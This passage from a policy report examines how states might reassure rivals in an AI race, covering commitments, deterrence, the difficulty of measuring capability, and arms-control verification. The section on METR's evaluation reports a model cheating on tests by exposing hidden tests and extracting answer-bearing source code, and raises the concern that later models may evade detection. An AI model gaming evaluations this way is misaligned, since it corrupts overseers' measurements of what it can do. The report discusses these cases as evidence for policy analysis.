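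The rival may also doubt that preventive action would work. If a strike had only a 50% chance of stopping the leader, and a failed strike did not change the leader's intentions, the 90% in the table would fall to 80%. A rival that expects to catch up also needs the leader's promise to last only until it does.

Nuclear weapons probably put the real cost of conflict well above 10 on this scale. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again, especially if a rival's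 AI were clearly improving itself very fast.

### Rules that a later government could change

Several of the measures Patell and Guest propose need no new technology. They think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be.

One way a leader could try to bind itself is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI systems to behave. The United States has already endorsed this principle in the UN Charter and in the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. A model trained on such a specification might refuse to help plan an attack on another country. But training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers intend, and anyone who holds a model's parameters can cheaply remove its refusals. The US government could make removal harder by requiring an audit, restricting access to the altered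 model and changing the specification only through a public process. Even then, a rival would learn mainly what American officials intended when they adopted the rules.

Congress could also take back some control over the use of force. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who sends forces into hostilities without prior approval must report to Congress within 48 hours and end the operation within 60 days unless Congress authorises it. Presidents have found ways around these limits. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", and the Trump administration held that its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme needed no approval.

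An AI-enabled first strike would fit such rules even less well. A reform bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week. A cyberattack by AI systems might take an hour and involve no soldiers. Covert action creates another gap. The president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees beforehand, but can sometimes do so afterwards "in a timely fashion", and Congress and the White House have disagreed about what that means. Patell and Guest suggest a fixed deadline. They would also stop the Defense Department from waiving its usual reports to Congress on secret weapons programmes that use AI.

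These rules would give more officials a chance to object, but in the signalling game they would raise m only slightly. Voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seems to benefit. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky et al., 2026) reviews research on the political penalties leaders face for backing down from threats. It finds evidence that these penalties exist, but much less evidence that they are usually large enough to bind a government. New rules on AI-derived weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that the weapons are coming.

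Sawada and colleagues propose a different use of law, in which a state commits itself to a rule for sending signals before it knows how strongly it will feel about a future dispute. Because the rule defines what each action means, sending a signal can require little sacrifice. Their model concerns willingness to fight, but a similar law could help a state signal restraint. It could, for example, require the United States to notify China whenever the government removed a sovereignty safeguard from one of its models. China could then take the absence of a notice as evidence that the safeguards were still in place, although it would still have to believe that American officials were obeying the law.

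### Escrowed chips and weapons that cannot strike first

A penalty that does not depend on voters could be much larger. The penalty could be money held in escrow, but if the money had a fixed return date, a hostile government could wait until then. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using AI chips. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely for as long as it liked. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them.

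Placing chips abroad looks like the most practical of the stronger measures, because the chips would stay useful to their owner. But a dominant United States might try to take them back by force, although it would have to surprise both the host and the rival. It could also build so many chips at home that losing the others hardly mattered, so the number abroad would have to grow with the total. Finding a host would also be difficult, because Beijing may expect any country that Washington trusts with its chips to side with Washington.

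Other measures would remove a state's ability to attack instead of punishing it for attacking. Patell and Guest call these foreclosure guarantees. One example is an active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to believe that the United States could not remove this restriction and had no large arsenal of weapons without it. The weapon would also have to recognise an attack correctly, even though its owner would have reason to fake one and an enemy would have reason to hide one.

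A simpler lock might disable a missile whenever it entered a particular country's airspace. This would be harder to fool, but it would also stop the missile's owner from using it to retaliate against that country. Even a purely defensive weapon can be threatening. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could help a state build a leak-proof missile defence, which would cancel out its rival's nuclear deterrent. If the United States could stop every incoming missile, China would have more reason to fear America's other weapons.

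Patell and Guest also consider automatic degradation, in which evidence of a first strike triggers damage to the attacker's own assets, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres. Their precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party complained of serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025 to bring the sanctions back, over Russian and Chinese objections. But in that case strong states were penalising a weaker one, whereas a dominant state would have to let an automatic system cripple its own forces. An enemy could also disarm it by faking evidence of a first strike.

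Guarantees about AI models have further gaps. A model that refuses to design weapons may still make scientific discoveries that people can use to make weapons, or help build a successor that does not refuse. Developers could try to make every model pass its refusals on to its successor, but this might make it harder to correct a model that had gone wrong. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept their more speculative measures today, and far from obvious that it should.

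### What could a shared commitment add?

Patell and Guest study promises that the United States makes alone, and leave open whether several countries could make stronger ones together. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argued that leading states can restrain themselves through shared institutions. He studied the settlements that followed major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. The winner's power is then at its peak, and weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. The winner gives up some of what it could take by force when it accepts common rules and gives other states a regular say. In return, other states accept its leadership, and it gains an order that may outlast its superiority. Ikenberry thought democracies were best at this because outsiders can see how they make decisions and try to influence the outcome.

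An institution could help with the type shift problem. Foreign officials who worked alongside Americans might notice a policy change early, and a new president would have to break with the institution openly instead of quietly rewriting a directive. Other members would also share an interest in punishing a breach.

The power shift problem is harder to solve this way. The leading state in Ikenberry's argument limits itself because it expects to weaken and wants rules that will protect it when it does. A state that expects its advantage to be permanent has no such reason to limit itself. His argument therefore applies to AI only if American leaders doubt their lead will last, or if they sign an agreement while they are still unsure who will win.

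Realists reply that institutions mostly reflect the balance of power, as John Mearsheimer argued in the 1990s. On this view, the United States treated western Europe and Japan with restraint after 1945 because it needed them against the Soviet Union. In 2003, with the Soviet Union gone, it invaded Iraq without authorisation from the UN Security Council and despite French and German opposition. Washington returned to the Council within months for resolutions on the occupation, so the war does not refute Ikenberry. But UN membership did not stop the strongest state from acting when it thought enough was at stake.

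The closest precedent for a shared commitment on AI is the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. That March, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, written for the State Department, proposed an international authority that would own or manage dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a stricter version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country be allowed to use its Security Council veto to escape it.

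The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should give up what first. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A treaty would first ban the bomb and require existing weapons to be destroyed within three months, and controls would follow. Baruch's order required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the Americans kept their monopoly, whereas Gromyko's required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

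In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved the American plan in late December by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Besides the order of concessions, Moscow objected to losing its veto and to intrusive inspections, and it was already working on a bomb, so Stalin might have rejected any version of the plan.

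Negotiators can sometimes ease this problem by dividing an exchange into small steps. If going first would expose a state to a loss of 100, going in ten equal steps would expose it to a loss of about 10 at a time. This could work for AI chips, which governments can put under international control in batches, but it works less well for knowledge. American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb even if the United States had destroyed all its bombs, and a company that deletes a model still knows how to train another.

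Rendall and colleagues note that proposals to regulate superintelligence through an international agency, or to concentrate advanced AI research in an international monopoly, face some of the obstacles that have long blocked control of atomic energy. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if these proposals fail. They also suggest that a state could signal cooperative intent by giving away methods for keeping AI under human control. Sharing these methods would probably make accidents less likely, but it would be a weak signal. As they point out, no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so even a hostile leader would have reason to share them.

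### Doubts about a decisive lead

All these measures would matter less if AI could not give any state a decisive advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects some of the strongest claims that it could, including a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance of a decisive advantage above 50% if one country alone develops superintelligence, and warns that other countries could not then enforce any treaty it had signed earlier. The 50% figure is the author's judgement, not the output of a model.

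James Fearon, whose work on costly signals underlies much of this debate, disagrees. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that AI would not make possible a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against such a power. The attacker could not test such a complicated operation in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its computers from outside networks. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites a similar argument by Edward Geist that AI may make a disarming strike harder by helping armed forces deceive each other.

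In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that there will be a single moment when one state pulls decisively ahead. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Many of its advantages would take years to have practical effects, because people would still have to validate discoveries and manufacture products.

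Fearon's argument depends on defenders adapting in time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the Columbia-class submarines that will carry American nuclear missiles. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI greatly speeds up science, an attacker might find ways to defeat the submarines before the navy could modify them.

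Even if the doubters are right, this reassures rivals only if they share those doubts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the mere impression that an adversary can locate nuclear submarines and missiles could undermine deterrence. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, similarly argues that a state may act preventively because it fears a disarming strike that is technically impossible.

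If nuclear deterrence survives, it provides the penalty that Patell and Guest seek, at least against an attempt to destroy a nuclear power. Promises would then matter mainly for preventing sabotage and economic pressure, where the leader has less to gain and ordinary penalties are more likely to outweigh the temptation.

### Deterrence instead of trust

Other critics accept that a decisive lead is possible and conclude that states should prevent it instead of trusting whoever gets it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose mutual assured AI malfunction. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, summarises their argument as a forecast that great powers will use cyberattacks on data centres, or even physical strikes on computing and energy sites, to stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. The proposal avoids the power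 shift problem because states make and carry out their threats while each can still hurt the other.

Mazarr thinks the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of the other's AI sites without using nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how much progress by a rival would justify an attack, and a state that reached superintelligence quickly enough could prevent one. He fears that both governments would be ready to strike on ambiguous evidence. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think the arrangement can be stable only if each side can monitor and sabotage the other's projects. Each side would need security that keeps out terrorists but not the rival government.

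Cold War deterrence rested on the ability to retaliate after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would be worthwhile. Suppose the strike succeeds with probability π, and the attacker suffers damage D if it fails. Leaving aside a fixed cost, the strike is worthwhile only if the value of the prize exceeds (1 − π)D/π. If D is 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 1,000 when the strike has an even chance of success, and more than 9,000 when the chance is one in ten. A state can therefore deter attack by protecting its weapons, which lowers π. According to the paper, the loser of an AI race would be unable to retaliate, so deterrence would fail. But the paper reaches this conclusion by assuming that the winner would dominate in every field, which Fearon denies.

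Mazarr proposes combining deterrence with promises. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, while the United States would also improve its intelligence, keep investing in AI, protect its infrastructure and preserve its ability to retaliate. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. In the earlier illustration, a rival that expects a decisive advantage has to be 90% sure that the leader's intent is benign if it would lose 10 from a conflict, but only 50% sure if it would lose 50. Protected data centres and secure retaliatory forces can therefore reduce the amount of reassurance needed.

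Deterrence still requires some reassurance, because of the assurance dilemma Pauly describes in the case of Iran. If American officials expected China to sabotage their AI projects or race ahead even after the United States had stopped, the threat of sabotage would only give them a reason to hurry.

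## Why does reassurance fail when capability is hard to observe?

Threats and promises about AI both depend on governments knowing roughly how advanced their rivals' AI is. A government that threatens to sabotage a project once it goes too far has to know how far it has gone, and one that promises to stop at some level has to be able to show that it stopped. Measuring what an AI model can do is much harder than counting battleships and missile silos with spies and satellites, even for testers whom the developer has invited in.

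### What invited testers could measure

METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR could not settle on a figure because the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model used its trial submissions to expose hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

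| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates range from a long working day to nearly seven working weeks, and METR considers none of them robust. Each way of counting cheating is also defensible. A model that cheats may be unable to do the task honestly, but finding an exploit in the testing software is itself a skill that might worry a rival government.

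METR had far better access to OpenAI's model than any rival government is likely to get. OpenAI gave it the final model, a version METR calls "railfree", and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it relied partly on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the published text. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A Chinese official relying on the evaluation would have to trust both an American tester and an American company.

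The software around a model can matter as much as the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports results on puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses, programs that pass information between a model and a task. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

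| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. An analyst with only the standard harness would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

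In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar change for GPT-5.6 Sol. After the change, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many news reports compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage, as it later admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Officials who follow a rival's progress through the press could easily have taken a change of harness for a leap in capability.

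Performance on puzzle games is a poor guide to military power. Outsiders can pay to use a released model and try better harnesses themselves, but they cannot do this with a model that its developer keeps private. A foreign government has to infer what a private model can do from indirect evidence, such as chip purchases, electricity use and the work of the developer's staff. Even if the government understood the model well, it could not tell from that whether the owner plans to defend networks or attack them.

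### Fear of a hidden breakthrough

When nobody can see how far a project has got, a rival may fear that it has already succeeded. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make. If everyone can see the investment, peace prevails. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (Monteiro) explains that rivals would respond to a visible investment with a preventive war, so the state does not make it. If the investment can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to finish it in secret and present the others with a fait accompli. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence.

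The rival in the earlier signalling game attacks if it puts the chance of exploitation above 10%. Suppose it initially sees a 20% chance that a hostile leader has a secret project that will soon give the leader a decisive advantage. The rival's intelligence services would find such a project half the time. If they search and find nothing, the chance falls to 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, so the rival still attacks. If they could find 60% of such projects, the same empty search would lower the chance to about 9%, and the rival would wait.

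Better intelligence can therefore prevent a war even when there is nothing to find. But Debs and Monteiro's result depends on a credible threat of preventive war, which is hard to make against AI development. Companies build data centres to earn money, and a government can hardly threaten to bomb every commercial investment that might someday have military uses, so even seeing everything a rival does would not be enough to deter it.

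Uncertainty can also make a rival less likely to attack. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that existing models predict too much war because they ignore how states keep revising their estimates of future power and allow for error in those estimates. If so, a sudden shift in power towards one side is less dangerous than older theories suggest, and the paper finds support for this in data on power shifts and wars between states.

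The two arguments concern different doubts. In the example, the rival attacks because it cannot tell whether a secret project exists. If it also thought that such a project had only an even chance of producing a decisive advantage, the 11% would fall to under 6% and it would wait. Doubts about what AI can do make preventive war less likely, while doubts about what a rival has already done make it more likely. As systems improve, governments could become surer of what AI can do but remain unsure of what their rivals have done, which would make preventive war more likely.

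In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps similarly thinks the main danger is a long stretch of ambiguity, in which states misjudge one another's capabilities and intentions, before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. A faster and more transparent race might therefore be safer, because it would give governments a shared understanding of the risks sooner. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed itself is the danger because it rewards companies and countries for cutting corners on safety. Kreps's argument also requires the race to stay transparent, which is hard to expect from governments and companies trying to beat each other.

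### Proving that something does not exist

A leader accused of having a secret system will struggle to prove that it doesn't, even if the accusation is false. Tests can show that a model has a capability, but a bad score may only mean that the testers used the wrong harness. Testers can also examine only the models that the developer gives them.

Iraq faced this problem before the American invasion of 2003. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes how American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that the programmes were continuing. The agencies had almost no direct evidence and relied on presumption. Because Iraq had hidden weapons work before, they thought a search was about as likely to find nothing whether or not the programmes were continuing,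 so finding nothing did not change their minds.

METR's evaluation contains a similar problem. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's visible bad behaviour, since it suggested that OpenAI could also catch worse behaviour. METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. This caution is sensible for a safety tester, but a rival government that reasoned the same way would find both good and bad results alarming, so the leader could not reassure it with any result.

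Debs and Monteiro thought inspections could not prove that Iraq had no programme to build weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could have watched every possible site, and that the American-led Iraq Survey Group managed a search of this kind after the invasion at modest cost. But the group worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen. AI also leaves less to find than a nuclear programme does, since a model's parameters fit on ordinary drives. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that secret data centres may be hard to detect and that the science of evaluation is too young to verify many important properties of AI systems.

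### When restraint reveals a capability

A government that visibly holds back also signals to others that it may have a capability to restrain. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals. American physicists had stopped publishing them to protect a secret, but Flyorov took their absence as a sign that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb and wrote to Stalin.

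An attempt to reassure a rival can backfire for the same reason. Suppose the same rival sees a 20% chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and is 50% confident that the leader is benign. It therefore puts the chance of exploitation at 10% (20% × 50%), the most it will accept without attacking. The leader then announces strict new limits on how its armed forces may use its most powerful AI. The rival becomes 70% confident that the leader is benign, but it also reasons that nobody would write such rules without expecting to have a powerful system, and raises the chance of a decisive advantage to 40%. It now puts the chance of exploitation at 12% (40% × 30%), so it attacks. The announcement would have had to raise the rival's confidence to 75% to keep the chance of exploitation at 10%.

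The leader can reduce this effect by adopting the rules long before it has anything to restrain, or on a fixed schedule, so that other states learn nothing from the timing. It can also combine the rules with evidence about what it has built. But early rules are weak evidence of benign intent, because a hostile state loses little by promising not to use a weapon it doesn't expect to have for years.

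### Reasons to bluff and reasons to hide

Governments also have reasons to mislead others about where they stand. A state that is ahead may play down its lead to avoid preventive action, or exaggerate it to persuade its rival to give up. A state that is behind may claim to have nearly caught up so that others treat it as an equal in negotiations, or hide its progress until it is too late for anyone to respond. Because each state has reasons both to overstate and to understate its capability, others have little reason to believe what it says. Companies add to the confusion by making large claims to attract customers and investors.

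An honest demonstration would be more convincing, but it can destroy the advantage it demonstrates. Coe and Vaynman cite research by David Lindsey and Branislav Slantchev showing that a state may conceal its strength, even at the risk of war, because its opponent would otherwise take countermeasures. For example, if the United States proved that its AI could break into a Chinese network by revealing the flaw it had found, Chinese engineers would fix it.

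A state may also oppose inspections to hide its weakness, even if it isn't cheating. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of armaments partly because its stocks had fallen to what the Admiralty called "a dangerously low level". Ministers feared that if inspectors saw how little Britain had, France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States similarly worried that inspections would show Japan how weak American defences in the Philippines were.

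Outsiders can also mistake obstruction for a bluff. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors because he feared they would help his enemies overthrow him. They reject the popular explanation that he wanted Iran to think he still had forbidden weapons, following the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for it and much against it.

### How much can a state afford to show?

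Coe and Vaynman build a general theory on this fear. An arms control agreement has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side would do better to use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

An example with invented numbers shows how the trade-off can rule out agreement. A state gets 10 from an AI agreement if it complies, 20 if it cheats undetected, and −10 if it is caught cheating. It gets 0 without an agreement. Inspectors catch cheating with probability *x*, but inspection also exposes secrets, which reduces the state's payoff by 24*x* whether or not it cheats.

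Leaving aside the loss from exposed secrets, cheating is worth 20(1 − *x*) − 10*x*, or 20 − 30*x*. The state complies if this is no more than 10, so *x* must be at least 1/3. The state must also prefer the agreement to having none, which requires 10 − 24*x* to be at least 0. Agreement is therefore possible only if *x* is between 1/3 and about 0.42.

| Chance of detection (*x*) | Payoff from complying | Payoff from cheating | What the state does |
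|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.2 | 9.2 | Signs and cheats |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.6 | Signs and complies |
| 0.5 | −2.0 | −7.0 | Refuses to sign |

Now suppose cheating is harder to spot, so that inspection at level *x* catches it with probability *x*/2. The state then complies only if *x* is at least 2/3. Inspection at that level exposes secrets worth 16, more than the 10 the agreement is worth, so no agreement is possible. In this example, agreement becomes impossible once inspection is more than a fifth less effective than it was at first. A bigger temptation to cheat can also rule out agreement. If undetected cheating were worth 30, perhaps because it promised a large lead in AI, *x* would have to be at least 1/2 even with inspection as effective as it was at first, and that would expose too much.

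The example simplifies Coe and Vaynman's model by treating the harm from exposure as fixed. In their model, the inspecting side's temptation to use what it learns sets the upper limit on inspection. The inspected state refuses because it cannot trust the inspector. Each side therefore has to reassure the other. A leader that wants to check a rival's AI projects must convince the rival that it won't use the visits to plan sabotage.

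Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection exposed no other secrets, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In the example, a state that could gain 1,000 by cheating undetected would then still comply if the chance of detection were about 98%. This result assumes that inspection can be made nearly perfect, and the difficulty of measuring AI capability casts doubt on that.

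Iraq had good reason to fear inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow its government while the inspections were taking place, and the CIA placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the security office that concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. American officials mostly took his obstruction as a sign of guilt.

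The negotiations on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s show how the trade-off can ease. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own sites either. The two sides then agreed on narrower ones. The Americans planned to use a sensor at one factory to show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. In the example, halving the harm from exposure to 12*x* would raise the upper limit from 0.42 to 0.83, enough for an agreement even with the less effective inspection.

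Coe and Vaynman's cases span very different weapons and periods, and the arms races they cover account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off didn't necessarily cause all of that spending, because governments that dislike an agreement for other reasons can cite espionage as an excuse. Some scholars consider domestic politics the main obstacle, but Coe and Vaynman reply that it is an obstacle mostly because the trade-off prevents inspections strict enough to satisfy each side's sceptics.

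### Why AI is harder to limit than missiles

In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They build on their earlier study of how civilian uses affected attempts to limit 24 military technologies. They compared the technologies on distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration, which is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology.

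Each property affects a different part of the trade-off. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need to see more to detect cheating. In the example, *x* had to rise from 1/3 to 2/3. When a technology is widespread, each inspection exposes more unrelated secrets, so the loss rises above 24*x*.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles after 1970: states agreed limits with little need for inspection | Warships: states agreed limits and checked them through their own intelligence |
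| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

Nuclear technology can be controlled even though its military use is hard to recognise. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. Governments let them in because a visit reveals little about the rest of the country's armed forces. In a large AI data centre, however, inspectors might come across the work of banks, hospitals, intelligence agencies and the army on the same machines.

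A technology can also move from one category to another. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, when military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, military missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known sites. The two governments then agreed on limits without on-site inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that the rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart. Both changes happened at about the same time, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

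Space weapons became harder to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft. In the 1960s, American analysts were confident that they could recognise a weapon in orbit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

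Vaynman and Volpe chose how to classify each technology, and other researchers might draw the lines differently. Only five of the 24 fell into the dead zone at any time, which is a small basis for predictions about AI. Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise through a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards, such as distinct hardware for military systems. This could help with systems that a government admits to using, but a state that wanted to cheat would run its military AI on civilian hardware.

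### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the one exception to the dead zone. It bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspections. It allows countries to keep dangerous germs for peaceful or protective purposes, so whether a laboratory is legal can depend on what its staff intend. An agreement that allowed powerful AI for defence but not for attack would have the same problem.

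President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The country gave up a real military capability, but Soviet officials could not see that it had done so. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme and later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme under Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. Alibek said he changed his mind only when he visited American sites in December 1991 and saw no sign of a weapons programme.

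An accident exposed part of the Soviet secret. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

Governments later spent more than six years negotiating to add inspections. The United States rejected a draft in 2001, arguing that the proposed visits would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. These objections can both be true, and a technology is in the dead zone when they are.

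The convention was possible without inspections partly because American officials thought biological weapons had little military value, especially for a country with nuclear weapons. In the numerical example, a state complies without inspection if undetected cheating is worth no more than 10. The United States seems to have valued cheating that low, but the Soviet Union did not. A ban on advanced AI would start from a worse position, because both leading governments already think being ahead is very valuable. The convention may still have discouraged countries without a programme from starting one. Its record suggests that a ban without inspection can set a standard for most states but does little to reassure the rivals who fear each other most.

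### When more information makes a race more dangerous

Even accurate information about a rival can do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing one.

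In a simple version with two teams, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. Otherwise, the other team could cut its own safety and overtake. A lead of 0.7 therefore means a 30% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance. Close races are more common than one-sided ones, and the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%. In their wider model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more information, more teams and greater enmity between teams all increased the danger.

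Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reached a less pessimistic result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model, a small lead makes winning more likely without guaranteeing it. Races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more. Rivals have less reason to cut corners if they discover that they are far apart, and more if they discover that they are close. Publishing everyone's capabilities can therefore be safer than leaving each side to know only its own.

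Both models suggest that the size of the gap matters. The United States leads China by roughly half a year on tests of released models, which looks close, so proof of an even smaller gap could make both sides less careful. Proof of a large gap might slow the race, but it could also frighten the side that is behind into preventive action, which neither model includes. The models also leave out agreements. Two governments that want to sign a limit on AI need information about each other to check that both are complying, even if the same information would make an unrestricted race worse.

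A state can sometimes show that it is respecting a limit without revealing how capable its best system is or how quickly it could build a better one. For example, the sensor for the Soviet missile factory only had to show the Americans whether a missile was banned. An AI equivalent would have to confirm that a data centre was not training a forbidden model, without revealing what else the centre was doing.

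## How much can verification show a rival?

The sensor at the Soviet missile factory had to check only one narrow claim. Verification of an AI agreement, meaning the procedures and tools one party uses to check that another keeps it, has to convince a rival of two much broader claims: that the AI systems it knows about comply, and that there are no others.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split each claim in two, which leaves inspectors with four things to establish.

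| Claim | What inspectors have to establish |
|---|---|
| Known systems comply | The owner produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it says |
| Known systems comply | Those models pass the agreed tests |
| No unknown systems exist | Known data centres do no undeclared work |
| No unknown systems exist | Nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered stocks of chips |

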